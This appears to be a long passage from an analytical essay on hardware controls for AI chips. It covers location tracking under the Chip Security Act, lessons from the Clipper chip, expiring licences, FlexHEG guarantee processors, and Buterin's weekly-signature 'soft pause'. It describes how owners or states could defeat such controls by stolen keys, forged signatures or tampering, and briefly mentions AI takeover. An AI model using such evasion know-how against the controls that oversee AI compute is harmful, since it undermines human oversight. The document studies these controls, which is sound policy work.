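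In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it. In public, the company had compared built-in chip controls with Clipper.

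Foster has an interest in the bill, but Nvidia's own products support him on the narrow point. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country they are in. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require the software at cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips. Voltgrid News reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips, but that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or what happens to a company that refuses. The association's word "untested" is still partly fair, because these are mostly customers who chose to install the software, and a smuggler would be trying to defeat it.

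Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US intelligence officials reportedly suspect the former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated Huang 11 days later. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

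Supporters had been trying since at least July to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Beijing objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On the day Huang testified, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach all three. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that this was the last approval the sponsors needed from congressional leaders, and that the text could appear within days. Congress still has to vote on it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gave at least a couple of the chip measures as high as a 65 per cent chance of passing.

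### Privacy in a data centre

In 1999, critics objected that a processor number would track one person from site to site. A data-centre chip belongs to a company, may serve thousands of people in a day, and sits in a building whose address is rarely secret. The chip's reply to a landmark server reveals which chip answered, roughly how far away it is and that it was switched on, but not what it was calculating or for whom. The CAIS Action Fund claims that timing protects privacy "without enabling government surveillance", which is about right for the signal itself.

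The privacy concern would return if the same rule covered home computers. This could happen because the 2025 bill defined its chips by export class, and a top gaming card can exceed the export threshold. A buyer abroad could then own a home computer that regularly reported to an official network. A location accurate to 20 miles would reveal the owner's city but not the house, though a year of replies would also show when the machine was on and when it moved. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting cards sold to consumers, but the rule would then miss anyone who built a cluster from them.

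The risk of tracking also depends on who can request a chip's signature. Any website could have read the Pentium III's number, which made it so useful for tracking people. If any program running on an AI chip could request the signature, a cloud customer's software could repeatedly recognise the same hardware. Engineers can prevent this by making the chip respond only to approved landmarks.

The records could reveal more than the signals. An official who combined a registry of locations and users with a cloud company's customer files could see which firms were using chips, how many, and where. Gilmore's worry about later governments applies here too, most of all to foreign companies, which would be giving the information to a government they cannot vote out. CSIS asks whether such measures will preserve foreign trust in American technology.

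The bill requires reports only on chips that fail a check, which is much easier to reconcile with privacy than the full record Rehman wants. Operators could keep the results of successful checks themselves and delete them after a fixed time. Officials would then learn about suspicious chips without learning where everyone else's are, but they would also lack the inventory that a future treaty might need.

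Location reporting alone doesn't stop an owner from using a chip. Foster intends to go further in the new year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to pass a licence check before it could connect.

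## Building limits into the chip

Foster's licence would build a government rule into the hardware. The United States tried this in 1993 with the Clipper chip, and Nvidia cites Clipper's failure as a reason not to try again. Clipper was meant to let officials read messages, whereas most proposals for AI chips call for mechanisms that would report a chip's location, limit its use or switch it off.

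### How Clipper worked

In September 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into a telephone and encrypted calls with the 56-bit Data Encryption Standard. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T's research laboratory, recalled in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA hurriedly drew up an alternative, and that AT&T adopted it in return for a large government order. On 16 April 1993 the White House called the scheme a "voluntary program" in its *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993).

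The chip encrypted calls with Skipjack, an NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. An eavesdropper would have to try about 17 million times as many keys as for a 56-bit cipher. Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid wrote in *Key Escrowing Today* that the NSA kept Skipjack secret so that nobody could build a version without the government's means of access. Denning had reviewed the cipher for the government, and Smid managed the escrow programme.

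Each chip held a serial number, a unique secret key and a "family" key that all the chips shared. When technicians programmed a chip, they split the unique key into two parts, one for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and one for the Treasury. They used an operation called exclusive-or, which compares two strings of bits and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If a four-bit key is 1011 and the first part is a random 0110, the second part is 1101. Combining the two parts the same way gives back 1011, but neither part alone reveals anything about the key.

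A wiretap on a Clipper call would have worked like this:

1. The two telephones agreed on a new key for the call.
2. Each chip encrypted a copy of that key with its own secret key, added its serial number and a short check value, and encrypted the whole package with the family key. Engineers called the package the law enforcement access field.
3. The chip sent the access field along with the call. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a field that passed its check.
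4. Police who had tapped the line opened the field with the family key and read the serial number.
5. They sent the number to both agencies with confirmation of their legal authority. Officers from the agencies brought the two parts of the chip's key, and a special machine combined them and decrypted the call.

Officials divided the duties to make abuse harder. The officers who held the parts of a chip's key had no machine for decrypting calls, and the police had to erase the key when their authority to listen ended. But the key could decrypt every call the chip had ever encrypted, including calls outside the court order, so preventing abuse still depended a good deal on the police obeying the rules.

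### Why Clipper failed

Clipper could help the police only if the people they wanted to tap bought it. Walker (1994), a former NSA employee who ran a computer security company, gave a Senate subcommittee a rough calculation. Americans had about 500 million telephones, and 250,000 Clipper devices seemed a reasonable sales forecast. If the police tapped 5,000 telephones a year, they would come across a Clipper device two or three times a year. Running the two escrow centres would cost $6 million a year, or about $2.4 million for each of those taps. Even two or three taps a year depended on criminals buying Clipper as often as everyone else, and a careful criminal would choose a device the government couldn't read. AT&T was already selling one, with a different cipher and no escrow.

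The public also opposed Clipper. In a 1994 poll for *Time* and CNN, 80 per cent of Americans were against it once they had heard what it was. The cipher was secret, and two executive-branch agencies held the keys. Walker thought the officials were honest and the keys reasonably safe. He believed most Americans would accept escrow if Congress passed a law for it and the courts kept the keys. He was less hopeful about foreign buyers. The government would let companies export Clipper, but a German firm had little reason to buy a telephone whose calls American agencies could decrypt.

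Blaze found a design flaw in 1994 while testing a related chip that the NSA had given him. The check on the access field was so weak that a user could, with some effort, send a field that the receiving chip accepted but the police couldn't use, and still use the strong cipher. *The New York Times* reported the flaw on its front page, and Blaze shared a draft of the paper with the cypherpunks' list in *Paper available via ftp* (1994).

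NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* correctly noted that Blaze's method did not help anyone listen to other people's calls and was too slow for telephone use. It also said the designers had always known that a determined user could disable the access feature. This was an awkward admission, because that feature was the chip's main selling point to the police.

Blaze thinks the flaw at most hastened Clipper's end. A growing store of keys would have tempted spies and thieves, and Clipper required special hardware just as encryption in software was becoming almost free. AT&T was the only company that made a complete product with it, and by 1996 Clipper was dead. Its absence did little visible harm to wiretapping. In 2010 American investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never kept them from getting the evidence. Blaze thinks this was because they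 could usually get the unencrypted message from a computer at one end.

### Trusted computing

The next fight was over security chips in ordinary computers. In 1999 Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed an alliance to add such a chip, now called the Trusted Platform Module. The module stores secret keys and records which programs the computer loads when it starts. It can sign that record, which lets a company check over a network what the computer is running. In 2002 Microsoft announced Palladium, a more ambitious system that would have used such hardware.

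Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, warned that film studios and software companies could use this to control what people did with their own machines, for example by refusing to deal with any computer that ran a rival's program. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called it "treacherous computing". In 2003 Seth Schoen of the EFF suggested an "owner override" that would let owners make the module sign a false record. This would have protected owners from such pressure, but anyone who distrusted an owner could no longer have relied on the module's signature.

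Microsoft dropped most of Palladium, but the security module it relied on became common, and Windows 11 requires one. Not every cypherpunk objected to the technology. In 2004 Hal Finney ran a digital-money server on a tamper-resistant IBM processor that could prove to users which program it was running, so they did not have to trust him not to forge money. Hardware that its owner cannot override may protect people whom the owner could otherwise cheat. Some designers of AI chip controls hope to use it to protect governments from being cheated by each other.

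### Licences that expire

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in or attached to a chip that report or restrict how the chip is used. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), the think-tank study that did most to bring them into the chip debate, appeared three months after BIS asked the public for such ideas. It argued that officials could allow more exports if chips stopped working for unauthorised users. Much of the technology already existed. iPhones use on-chip security to block unauthorised apps, and many online games use the Trusted Platform Module to catch cheats.

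The central proposal was an operating licence, which the chip has to renew.

1. The chip makes up a random number and signs it with its secret key.
2. The licensing authority, which could be the manufacturer or a regulator, checks which chip is asking. It then signs a licence containing the random number and an allowance of time or computing.
3. The chip checks the signature against the authority's public key, which the manufacturer has fixed in the hardware.
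4. The chip counts the allowance down as it works. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows drastically or stops.

As in a location check, the random number makes old replies useless. The authority sends permission to run, not orders to stop, because the owner controls the chip's connection and could block a stop order. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch. According to Ansari, RAND researchers described a version in 2024 in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Intel already sells some processors with features that customers pay to unlock.

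A chip that limits use to a set amount of time needs a clock that its owner can't set back, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes a reliable clock among its requirements. Limiting the number of operations instead removes the need for such a clock.

An owner might also open the chip and bypass the circuit that checks the licence. James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) therefore proposes scattering thousands of small checking circuits across the chip, each controlling something the chip needs in order to work, so that bypassing one would achieve very little. Each circuit takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need about 400 million, or half a per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

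### Limits on linking chips

A different kind of limit would leave each chip at full speed but prevent owners from joining many chips into a training cluster. The manufacturer would assign chips to a fixed group, with fast connections inside the group and slow connections to any other chip. One proposal, which Ansari traces to the BIS request for ideas, would allow less than one gigabyte per second outside the group.

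That is a severe limit for training. For a model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, chips send 20 gigabytes each time they exchange a full set of corrections. An H100 can send that to a neighbouring chip in less than a tenth of a second, but at one gigabyte per second it would take 20 seconds. A small group of chips could still run a finished model for customers, who need only send and receive text.

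But developers are learning to train models with fewer data exchanges, as Prime Intellect did across three continents. Ansari found no published analysis of how slow the links would have to be to prevent frontier training without hampering ordinary scientific computing.

### Flexible guarantees

Expiring licences and cluster limits each enforce one rule. Petrie and colleagues wanted hardware that could enforce rules nobody has written yet. Their design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), was a project for ARIA, a British government research funder. It puts a second computer, called the guarantee processor, between the AI chip and the outside world, and seals both in a tamper-proof enclosure.

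The guarantee processor has access to all the data and instructions that go in and out of the chip. It can sign statements about the work, such as that a training run used less than a certain amount of computing, which states could use to check one another's compliance with a treaty. It can also block work that breaks a rule. The authorities change the rules by sending out new software, and a chip that misses an update, perhaps one every three months, stops working or allows only a basic set of uses. If someone opens the enclosure, a circuit erases the secret keys and may also blow tiny fuses that ruin the chip. The designers kept this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

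The last column of the table gives Ansari's ratings from April 2026. "Needs research" means the idea is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means nobody has a clear way to build it.

| Mechanism | What it stores | What it signs or checks | What it blocks | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | The authority's public key, the chip's secret key, the remaining allowance | Signs requests and checks licences | Full-speed work without a licence | Needs research |
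| Cluster limit | The identities of the chips in its group | Checks that another chip belongs to the group | Fast links to other chips | Speculative |
| FlexHEG | A secret key, the current rules, records of past work | Signs statements about work and checks new rules | Work that breaks the rules | Needs research |

CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading chip companies could develop secure operating licences in 18 months to four years. More than two years later, Ansari still listed hardware off-switches among the ideas without a prototype. But the CNAS estimate assumed a serious effort by those companies, and Nvidia has publicly opposed the idea. Once the chips existed, replacing enough of the old ones would take about four more years.

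Nobody has published a reliable price for a complete FlexHEG. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use 5 per cent of the chip's cost as an example, or 10 per cent with duplicate parts. For a $30,000 chip, 5 per cent would be $1,500, whereas checking the chip's location by timing would cost at most $12.50 a year. The loss of speed could matter more, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out how much passing all of a chip's data through another processor would slow it down.

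The hardest part is protecting the chip from a government that owns it and has a laboratory. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists resistance to such attackers as an open problem. CNAS and Ansari both suggest accepting weaker protection, at least at first. If inspectors can visit, a tamper-evident seal may be enough, as it often is for nuclear material. Seals don't help in a country that doesn't admit inspectors, because nobody can check whether they have been broken.

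### Nvidia's post and the suspicion of the H20

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Washington had just cleared for sale to China again. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for location tracking and said American experts had called Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had either feature. Nvidia denied the allegation, but a social media account linked to Chinese state television soon repeated it.

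Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, so it had a reason to encourage the suspicion whether or not officials believed it. Customers had no easy way to disprove it, because the chips contain billions of transistors and Nvidia keeps the design confidential. Beijing could already cite the demands in Congress, though no American law yet required a tracking feature.

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* responded to both governments a few days later. It states that the company's chips contain none of these things and never should. It calls Clipper a "debacle" and argues that a kill switch would create a single point of failure, attract hackers and destroy trust in American technology. It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

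Nvidia's comparison with Clipper is partly misleading. The company writes that researchers found flaws that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system, but the flaw Blaze found let users avoid government eavesdropping and did not expose anyone's calls. That flaw is better evidence that owners will defeat a control than that the control will hurt them. Nvidia also lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and game consoles among the products that use its processors. CNAS proposed a rule limited to data-centre AI chips, which would probably not cover most of these products.

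The worry about a single point of failure doesn't depend on Blaze, though. In 2022 hackers stole two of Nvidia's certificates for signing Windows software, and criminals soon used them to disguise malicious programs. Hackers could also steal the key used to license AI chips.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act replied that the bill does not contain what Nvidia was attacking. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* lists three differences from Clipper: timing a chip's reply needs only a software update, the software can't read the owner's data, and companies would run the checks openly and contact the government only if they found a problem. The second difference matters most because Clipper was designed to let the government read users' data.

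The fund overstates the Act when it claims that it "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The provision it quotes only bars interpreting the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Nvidia could add one voluntarily, and a later Congress could require one.

The fund also says the chip's owner would control the software, so it would be the kind of optional feature Nvidia accepts. Officials could still investigate a chip whose owner had switched off the reply. But if the owner could forge the reply, the check would catch nobody, which was also the problem with Schoen's owner override.

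### Reading data and reporting location

All the main objections to Clipper apply to a chip that lets officials read data. Whoever stole the escrowed keys could have read private calls, an official with access could have spied on a rival, and foreign buyers had good reason to choose other products. None of the AI chip proposals described here would give officials such access.

FlexHEG comes closest, because the guarantee processor needs access to the work to assess it. Petrie and colleagues would limit its output to general conclusions and publish the whole design so that anyone could check it. Skipjack's secrecy ruled out that kind of scrutiny. Still, a malicious software update could change what the processor sends out, so the owner's privacy would depend on who can approve updates.

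Reporting a chip's location carries much less risk. Even a smuggler who stole the chip's secret key could only fake its location, not read its data. The main problem is foreign trust, because the H20 affair suggests that buyers, or their governments, may not distinguish between a chip that reports which country it is in and one that Washington can control.

### Limiting use

A limit on use is much easier to abuse when it is applied to one owner at a time than when it applies to everyone. If a developer needs a licence for each large training run, an official can refuse it for any reason, whereas a cap on cluster size that is the same for every chip can't easily be used to punish one company. Petrie and colleagues prefer general rules where they will work, but a general rule can also be unfair if the people who write it know which country it will restrict.

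Anyone who stole the key that approves new rules could lift the limits on every chip in the world or impose absurd ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs of countries each supply a guarantee processor, and that each chip work only when both processors agree. Neither bloc could then secretly permit forbidden work, but either could still halt the other's chips by making its own processor disagree.

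They also want international inspectors to oversee the factories and test a random sample of the finished devices. If a saboteur altered a thousand devices and inspectors tested one in every thousand produced, they would have about a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one altered device. Foreign governments would want checks like these because many cryptographers believe the NSA deliberately weakened an American encryption standard in the 2000s.

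A chip also cannot detect why someone wants a result. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches for security holes, which runs the same calculation whether the user means to repair or exploit them. Limits on use can restrict the amount and type of computing, but people must still make most judgements about purpose.

### Switching off

Nvidia's warning is most justified for the power to switch chips off. With expiring licences, the authority could stop a data centre just by not renewing them. A thief who stole the signing key could license smuggled chips but could not stop legitimate ones. A failure at the authority, however, would gradually stop everyone's chips as their licences expired.

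Longer licences make an outage less harmful. If each licence lasts 90 days and renewals are spread evenly, an outage of one day affects about one chip in 90, compared with one in seven if licences last a week. But a chip smuggled just after renewal can run for almost three months.

A location check can also become an off-switch. If a chip runs only after a landmark server confirms its location, whoever operates the server can stop the chip by not answering. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips contact the landmarks anonymously and accept answers from servers in several countries, which would make it harder to single out one owner.

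Several governments could also share the licensing power. Suppose five of them hold signing keys. If any one signature is enough, no single government can shut down a data centre, but the most lenient of the five effectively sets the policy. If all five must sign, any one of them can shut down everyone's data centres by refusing to sign. Requiring three signatures avoids both extremes, though three allies could still act against the other two. Ansari rates shared control of training runs as speculative, and thinks many states would refuse to let anyone else have the power to disable their chips.

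Petrie and colleagues would also guarantee some uses that no authority could withdraw, such as running small clusters or models already judged safe. They call this a kind of "bill of rights". These guarantees would protect a hospital from a distant political dispute, but nobody could reliably correct a mistake in them later, because the owner could refuse an update.

Governments can shut down AI systems without touching the hardware. A bipartisan bill that James (2026) describes in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or stop a model that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day. An American company would probably obey, because a court can reach its offices and bank accounts. An off-switch in the chip would be most useful against owners who would ignore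 the order, such as smugglers or hostile states, but they also have the strongest reasons to disable the switch. The switch would also act faster than a court if every data centre had to stop at once, the emergency Vitalik Buterin has in mind.

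## Defensive accelerationism and the soft pause

Vitalik Buterin wants a way to switch off most of the world's AI chips, but he distrusts almost everyone who might control it. Like the cypherpunks, he would rather protect people with mathematics than rely on good rulers. His plan is the clearest attempt to reconcile cypherpunk values with controls built into hardware.

### Favouring defence

*My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) responded to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen that called for pushing ahead with technology and markets. Buterin agreed that delaying technology does serious harm, citing a century of gains in life expectancy that far exceed the losses from two world wars. But he thought people should also choose which technologies to speed up, because pursuing profit would not automatically lead to the right ones.

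Buterin called his view d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. D/acc favours technologies that help defenders more than attackers, as long as they do not put a small group in charge. Air filters and cheap virus tests qualify because they can slow an epidemic without anyone ordering a lockdown, and encryption qualifies too. Bostrom's imagined device for monitoring everyone would also be a defence, but it would put a small group in charge. Unchained quotes Buterin's objection to plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and hoping they use it wisely.

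Buterin also polled people on three social media platforms, asking whether they would rather let someone monopolise a technology too dangerous for general use or delay it by ten years. Large majorities chose delay, whichever monopolist he suggested. People who answer his polls are not a representative sample of the public, but the result surprised him. It suggests that some people who distrust concentrated power will accept a restriction if it applies to everyone.

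Defence may not keep up with attack, though. A forum post, *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* (2025), argues that a small advantage in intelligence could bring a very large advantage in attack, and that a big group can build anything a small group can, and more. Buterin found a related criticism from AI safety researchers most persuasive. They argued that people have time to build defences if superintelligence is half a century away, but that if it is six years away, someone also has to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin's 2023 essay had not proposed a specific way to do that.

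### Liability first

In *d/acc*, published in January 2025, Buterin asked what regulation he would support if the risk was high and superintelligence might be five years off. He worried that lawmakers tend to write rules for existing technology. For example, a Californian bill of 2024 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and by the end of that year DeepSeek had trained V3 for about $6 million. He also thought that militaries were the most likely source of a catastrophe, and that governments usually exempt their own militaries from regulation.

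Legal liability, which Robin Hanson also favours, was Buterin's first choice. He would put much of it on users, because they decide what an AI is used for, and because making developers liable might push them towards identity checks and surveillance. Since many users could never pay for the damage from a disaster, he would also extend liability to the companies that develop models or offer them as a service.

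Buterin's most original suggestion was to make people liable for equipment that an AI hacks and then uses to cause a catastrophe. The owner of a badly secured laboratory machine would then have a reason to secure it. But liability does little to restrain an army. Buterin would add the soft pause if he became convinced that liability was too weak.

### Weekly signatures

The soft pause is the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Buterin thinks a year of work with wartime urgency could achieve as much as a hundred years of complacency. Governments could prepare for a pause by registering chips and checking their location, but he describes a more advanced method that works through the hardware.

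1. Manufacturers add a small trusted chip to all new industrial AI hardware. It can check the signatures of three major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties.
2. Every week each body signs a message that lets AI hardware run for another week.
3. Owners download the three signatures, and the trusted chip checks them.
4. In an emergency, at least one body stops signing. Within about a week, all the hardware with the lock stops.
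5. The hardware starts again once all three bodies sign.

Under the operating licence that CNAS proposed, the authority can refuse to license a particular chip. But Buterin's signatures are the same for every device, so the three bodies can't let one data centre run without giving every other data centre the means to run.

That is true only if the signatures become public. During a supposed pause, the three bodies could secretly pass them to a favoured army, whose chips would keep working while everyone else's stopped. Buterin mentions an option that would prevent this, in which the chip would require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers. Anyone could then copy the signatures. This option seems nearly essential if the aim is to bind governments.

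### Answers to the 1990s objections

Buterin objects to export controls mainly because they rest on trusting "our side, but not the other side". He criticises Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to win a decisive lead and then make China accept limits. Buterin fears that this strategy would combine the dangers of a race with those of concentrated power. If limits are necessary, he would rather negotiate equal ones.

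| 1990s objection | Feature of the soft pause | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Controls fail because the technology spreads | The lock is in the hardware, so evading it means making new chips or breaking the lock | Older chips and makers who refuse to take part |
| Code is speech | The lock ignores what the chip is computing | It still stops lawful work |
| Privacy is a condition of liberty | Chips need not identify themselves, and consumer hardware is exempt | Inspectors still have to look for unlocked chips |
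| Governments cannot be trusted | Three bodies must sign, and they sign for everyone or no one | Any one of them can stop everyone |
| Controls weaken security | None | The lock is a new target for attackers |
| Domestic companies lose business | All makers face the same rule | Makers outside the scheme gain customers |

The design does most to prevent selective use by one state. A US official could refuse a chip licence to a Chinese company, or grant one to an American company with good connections, but nobody could do either with Buterin's signatures. The design does much less to address Gilmore's worry that bad people will sometimes be in charge, because a bad signer could still stop everything.

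### Capturing a signer

Buterin does not name the three bodies. Existing international organisations depend on governments for money and appointments, so a powerful state could try to control one. A state that controlled one signer could start a pause but could not exempt its own locked chips, because they would need all three signatures to run.

A hostile state would therefore hurt itself too, but perhaps not much. If China had started a pause at the end of 2025, others would have borne more than nine-tenths of the loss. China would have lost even less if Huawei's chips had no lock. Requiring only two of the three signatures would remove this power to blackmail, but it would also let two bodies overrule a third that had correctly seen danger.

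A worldwide stop could also happen by accident. If each body had one chance in a thousand of failing to sign in any given week, the chance of at least one accidental stop in a year would be about 14 per cent. The bodies could sign several weeks ahead to avoid this, but then a real pause would take several weeks to start.

The hardware also does not end the pause after two years. All three bodies have to agree to restart, so any one of them could prolong the pause indefinitely. Engineers could make the lock open automatically after two years without signatures, but a smuggler could then store chips until they unlocked.

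### Chips without the lock

The lock would go into new hardware, and older chips would keep running. If the world's stock of computing power doubled every year and every new industrial chip had a lock, locked chips would make up 90 per cent of the total after a little over three years and 99 per cent after more than six and a half. If makers of a tenth of the new chips stayed out, a pause could never cut available computing power by more than 90 per cent.

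Buterin accepts some leakage because he does not want to put kill switches in laptops or bully small countries. But Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world had roughly 20 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so even a 99 per cent cut would have left about 200,000, enough to train GPT-4 more than 20 times in three months. It matters a great deal whether thousands of owners or one government own that hardware, because a single government would then have most of the computing power still running anywhere.

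The lock also depends on signatures that nobody can forge. Torpey (2026), in *Ethereum Founder Says Part of the Network's Cryptography Is 'No Longer Comfortably Safe'*, reports that on 6 December Buterin warned about the mathematics behind the signatures of Ethereum's validators, the computers that approve entries in its ledger. He thought breaking it was "maybe within nation-state reach". He based this on rumours about the findings that Anthropic and OpenAI have withheld, and no one has published an attack.

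Buterin's plan does not require the three bodies to use that kind of signature. Still, a state that could forge all three signatures could keep its chips running during a pause. If the lock also required a record on Ethereum, forged validator signatures might help the state fake that record.

### What a pause would cost

AI chips run existing models for customers as well as train new ones, so a pause would interrupt chatbots, coding tools and medical software along with dangerous research. Buterin deliberately designed the pause without exemptions. The guaranteed uses that Petrie and colleagues suggest would avoid some of this harm, but they could also let armies pass off military computing as a protected use.

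If 20 million H100 equivalents cost an average of $20,000 each and last five years, switching off 90 per cent of them for a year would waste about $72 billion in hardware. That excludes the value of the lost computing, which is probably much larger. Buterin claims only that having the switch would cost developers little until someone used it.

### Keeping it for emergencies

Buterin proposes using the switch if AI close to superintelligence began to risk catastrophic damage. He gives no measurable test, so the three bodies would have to judge when that had happened. The expense of stopping the world's data centres should discourage them from doing it over something minor, but a body that wanted a concession could get a lot just by threatening a shutdown.

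Sandfort's fear that one control leads to another applies here too. Buterin expects people to resist extending the lock to home computers because going online every week for a signature would be annoying. This is one of his weaker arguments, since most phones and laptops are online all day and would fetch the signature without their owners noticing.

His argument about exemptions is stronger. A legislature that orders data centres to shut down can easily exempt the army, but a lock that checks only for three universal signatures allows no exemptions. Manufacturers would have to make the lock's rules permanent to keep exemptions out, and then they could not repair it if its cryptography failed. If they allowed updates, whoever controlled the updates could later add a list of forbidden owners.

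### Critics on both sides

One early critic, quoted by Coinlive, called the idea naive without military enforcement, which the critic was sure would never happen. Buterin agreed that the task was daunting but thought it easier than other pauses, because governments would make the important decisions before the dangerous period and a government that wanted to cheat would need months to make new hardware. That is a good answer for a government that changes its mind during a crisis, but it doesn't cover one that orders unlocked chips years in advance, so inspectors would have to watch the factories.

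Libertarian critics worry more about enforcement. Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel* that the technology entrepreneur Max Hodak said at a *New York Times* DealBook event in November 2026 that a ban on AI training would require "an exhaustive surveillance state". He was answering Dan Hendrycks, who had called for a pause, and neither was discussing Buterin's design. That design would need less surveillance than a training ban, because nobody would have to find out what a chip is computing. Inspectors would still need to check large data centres and chip factories.

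Many safety writers think a year or two is too short. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by two of the group's researchers, Larsen and Dean, proposes that companies disclose how they use their computing power, let an independent auditor check, and move much of that power from making models more capable to serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by about a year. They call that delay "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to set up something more durable.

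Their plan keeps customers connected, but an auditor has to learn what each company's chips are doing. Buterin's plan keeps that information private by stopping everyone's chips. However, if researchers kept finding better training methods and factories kept making chips during the pause, developers could advance quickly when the signatures resumed.

Buterin calls both liability and the soft pause stopgaps. He expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. The pause is worthwhile only if people use it to build defences that still work after it ends.

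### Buterin's position since 2025

Buterin has kept to the main idea. In December 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a halt to building large AI data centres. Basu (2025), in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call To Pause AI Data Centres*, reports that Buterin preferred having the ability to cut computing power by 90 to 99 per cent.

Buterin has since been more explicit about how much delay he would accept. a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) presents his debate with Guillaume Verdon, a leader of the effective accelerationism (e/acc) movement, which wants progress as fast as possible. Coinlive reports Buterin's view that reaching AGI in eight years would be safer than in four, and that a four-year delay would be worthwhile but a 400-year one unacceptable. He doubted that humanity could choose the eight-year path.

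In late 2026 Buterin extended the same distrust to AI companies. Scott Alexander had criticised a campaign urging employees who think their company is building something catastrophic to resign and warn the public. Alexander wanted to preserve the option he calls Plan C, in which safety-minded companies race ahead, pause together at the critical moment, make their AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that in practice this amounts to openly seeking dominance, because both plans have the "good guys" build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, also disagrees with Alexander, but notes that he still supports a global pause.

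A pause under Plan C would begin and end when the leading companies chose. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), Buterin's alternative combines publicly available models with widely distributed defences, cryptographic checks and cross-border oversight. The public models would weaken the soft pause, because once a company publishes a model's weights, people can keep running it on any hardware without a lock. A pause would still limit how many copies they could run and how quickly anyone could train a successor.

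The lock is also hard to reconcile with Buterin's views on hardware. In an essay summarised by ChainCatcher, he argues that hardware should be open and verifiable because even the possibility of a backdoor makes people ask whether someone they trust built a device. An AI chip that stops on a signal from outside would raise the same question. Publishing the design would help, but a buyer in Beijing or Washington would also need a way to check that the finished chip matched it and contained no second, secret switch.

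## Proving compliance without revealing the work

Buterin's switch would work without anyone knowing what a chip is computing. A treaty that banned training runs above a certain size would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to find out which runs a company had done, and the company would not want them to see its data, its methods or the finished model. May's 1988 manifesto listed zero-knowledge proofs among the methods that would let strangers deal with each other anonymously. Researchers now want to use such proofs, and related tools, to check whether companies comply with limits on AI training.

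### Commitments, attestations and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment fixes data without revealing it. The usual way to make one is with a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long. Anyone who has the file can recompute the fingerprint, but nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its fingerprint or to find two files that share a fingerprint. A company can therefore publish the fingerprint of its training data today and show the data to an inspector next year, and the inspector can confirm that nobody has changed it.

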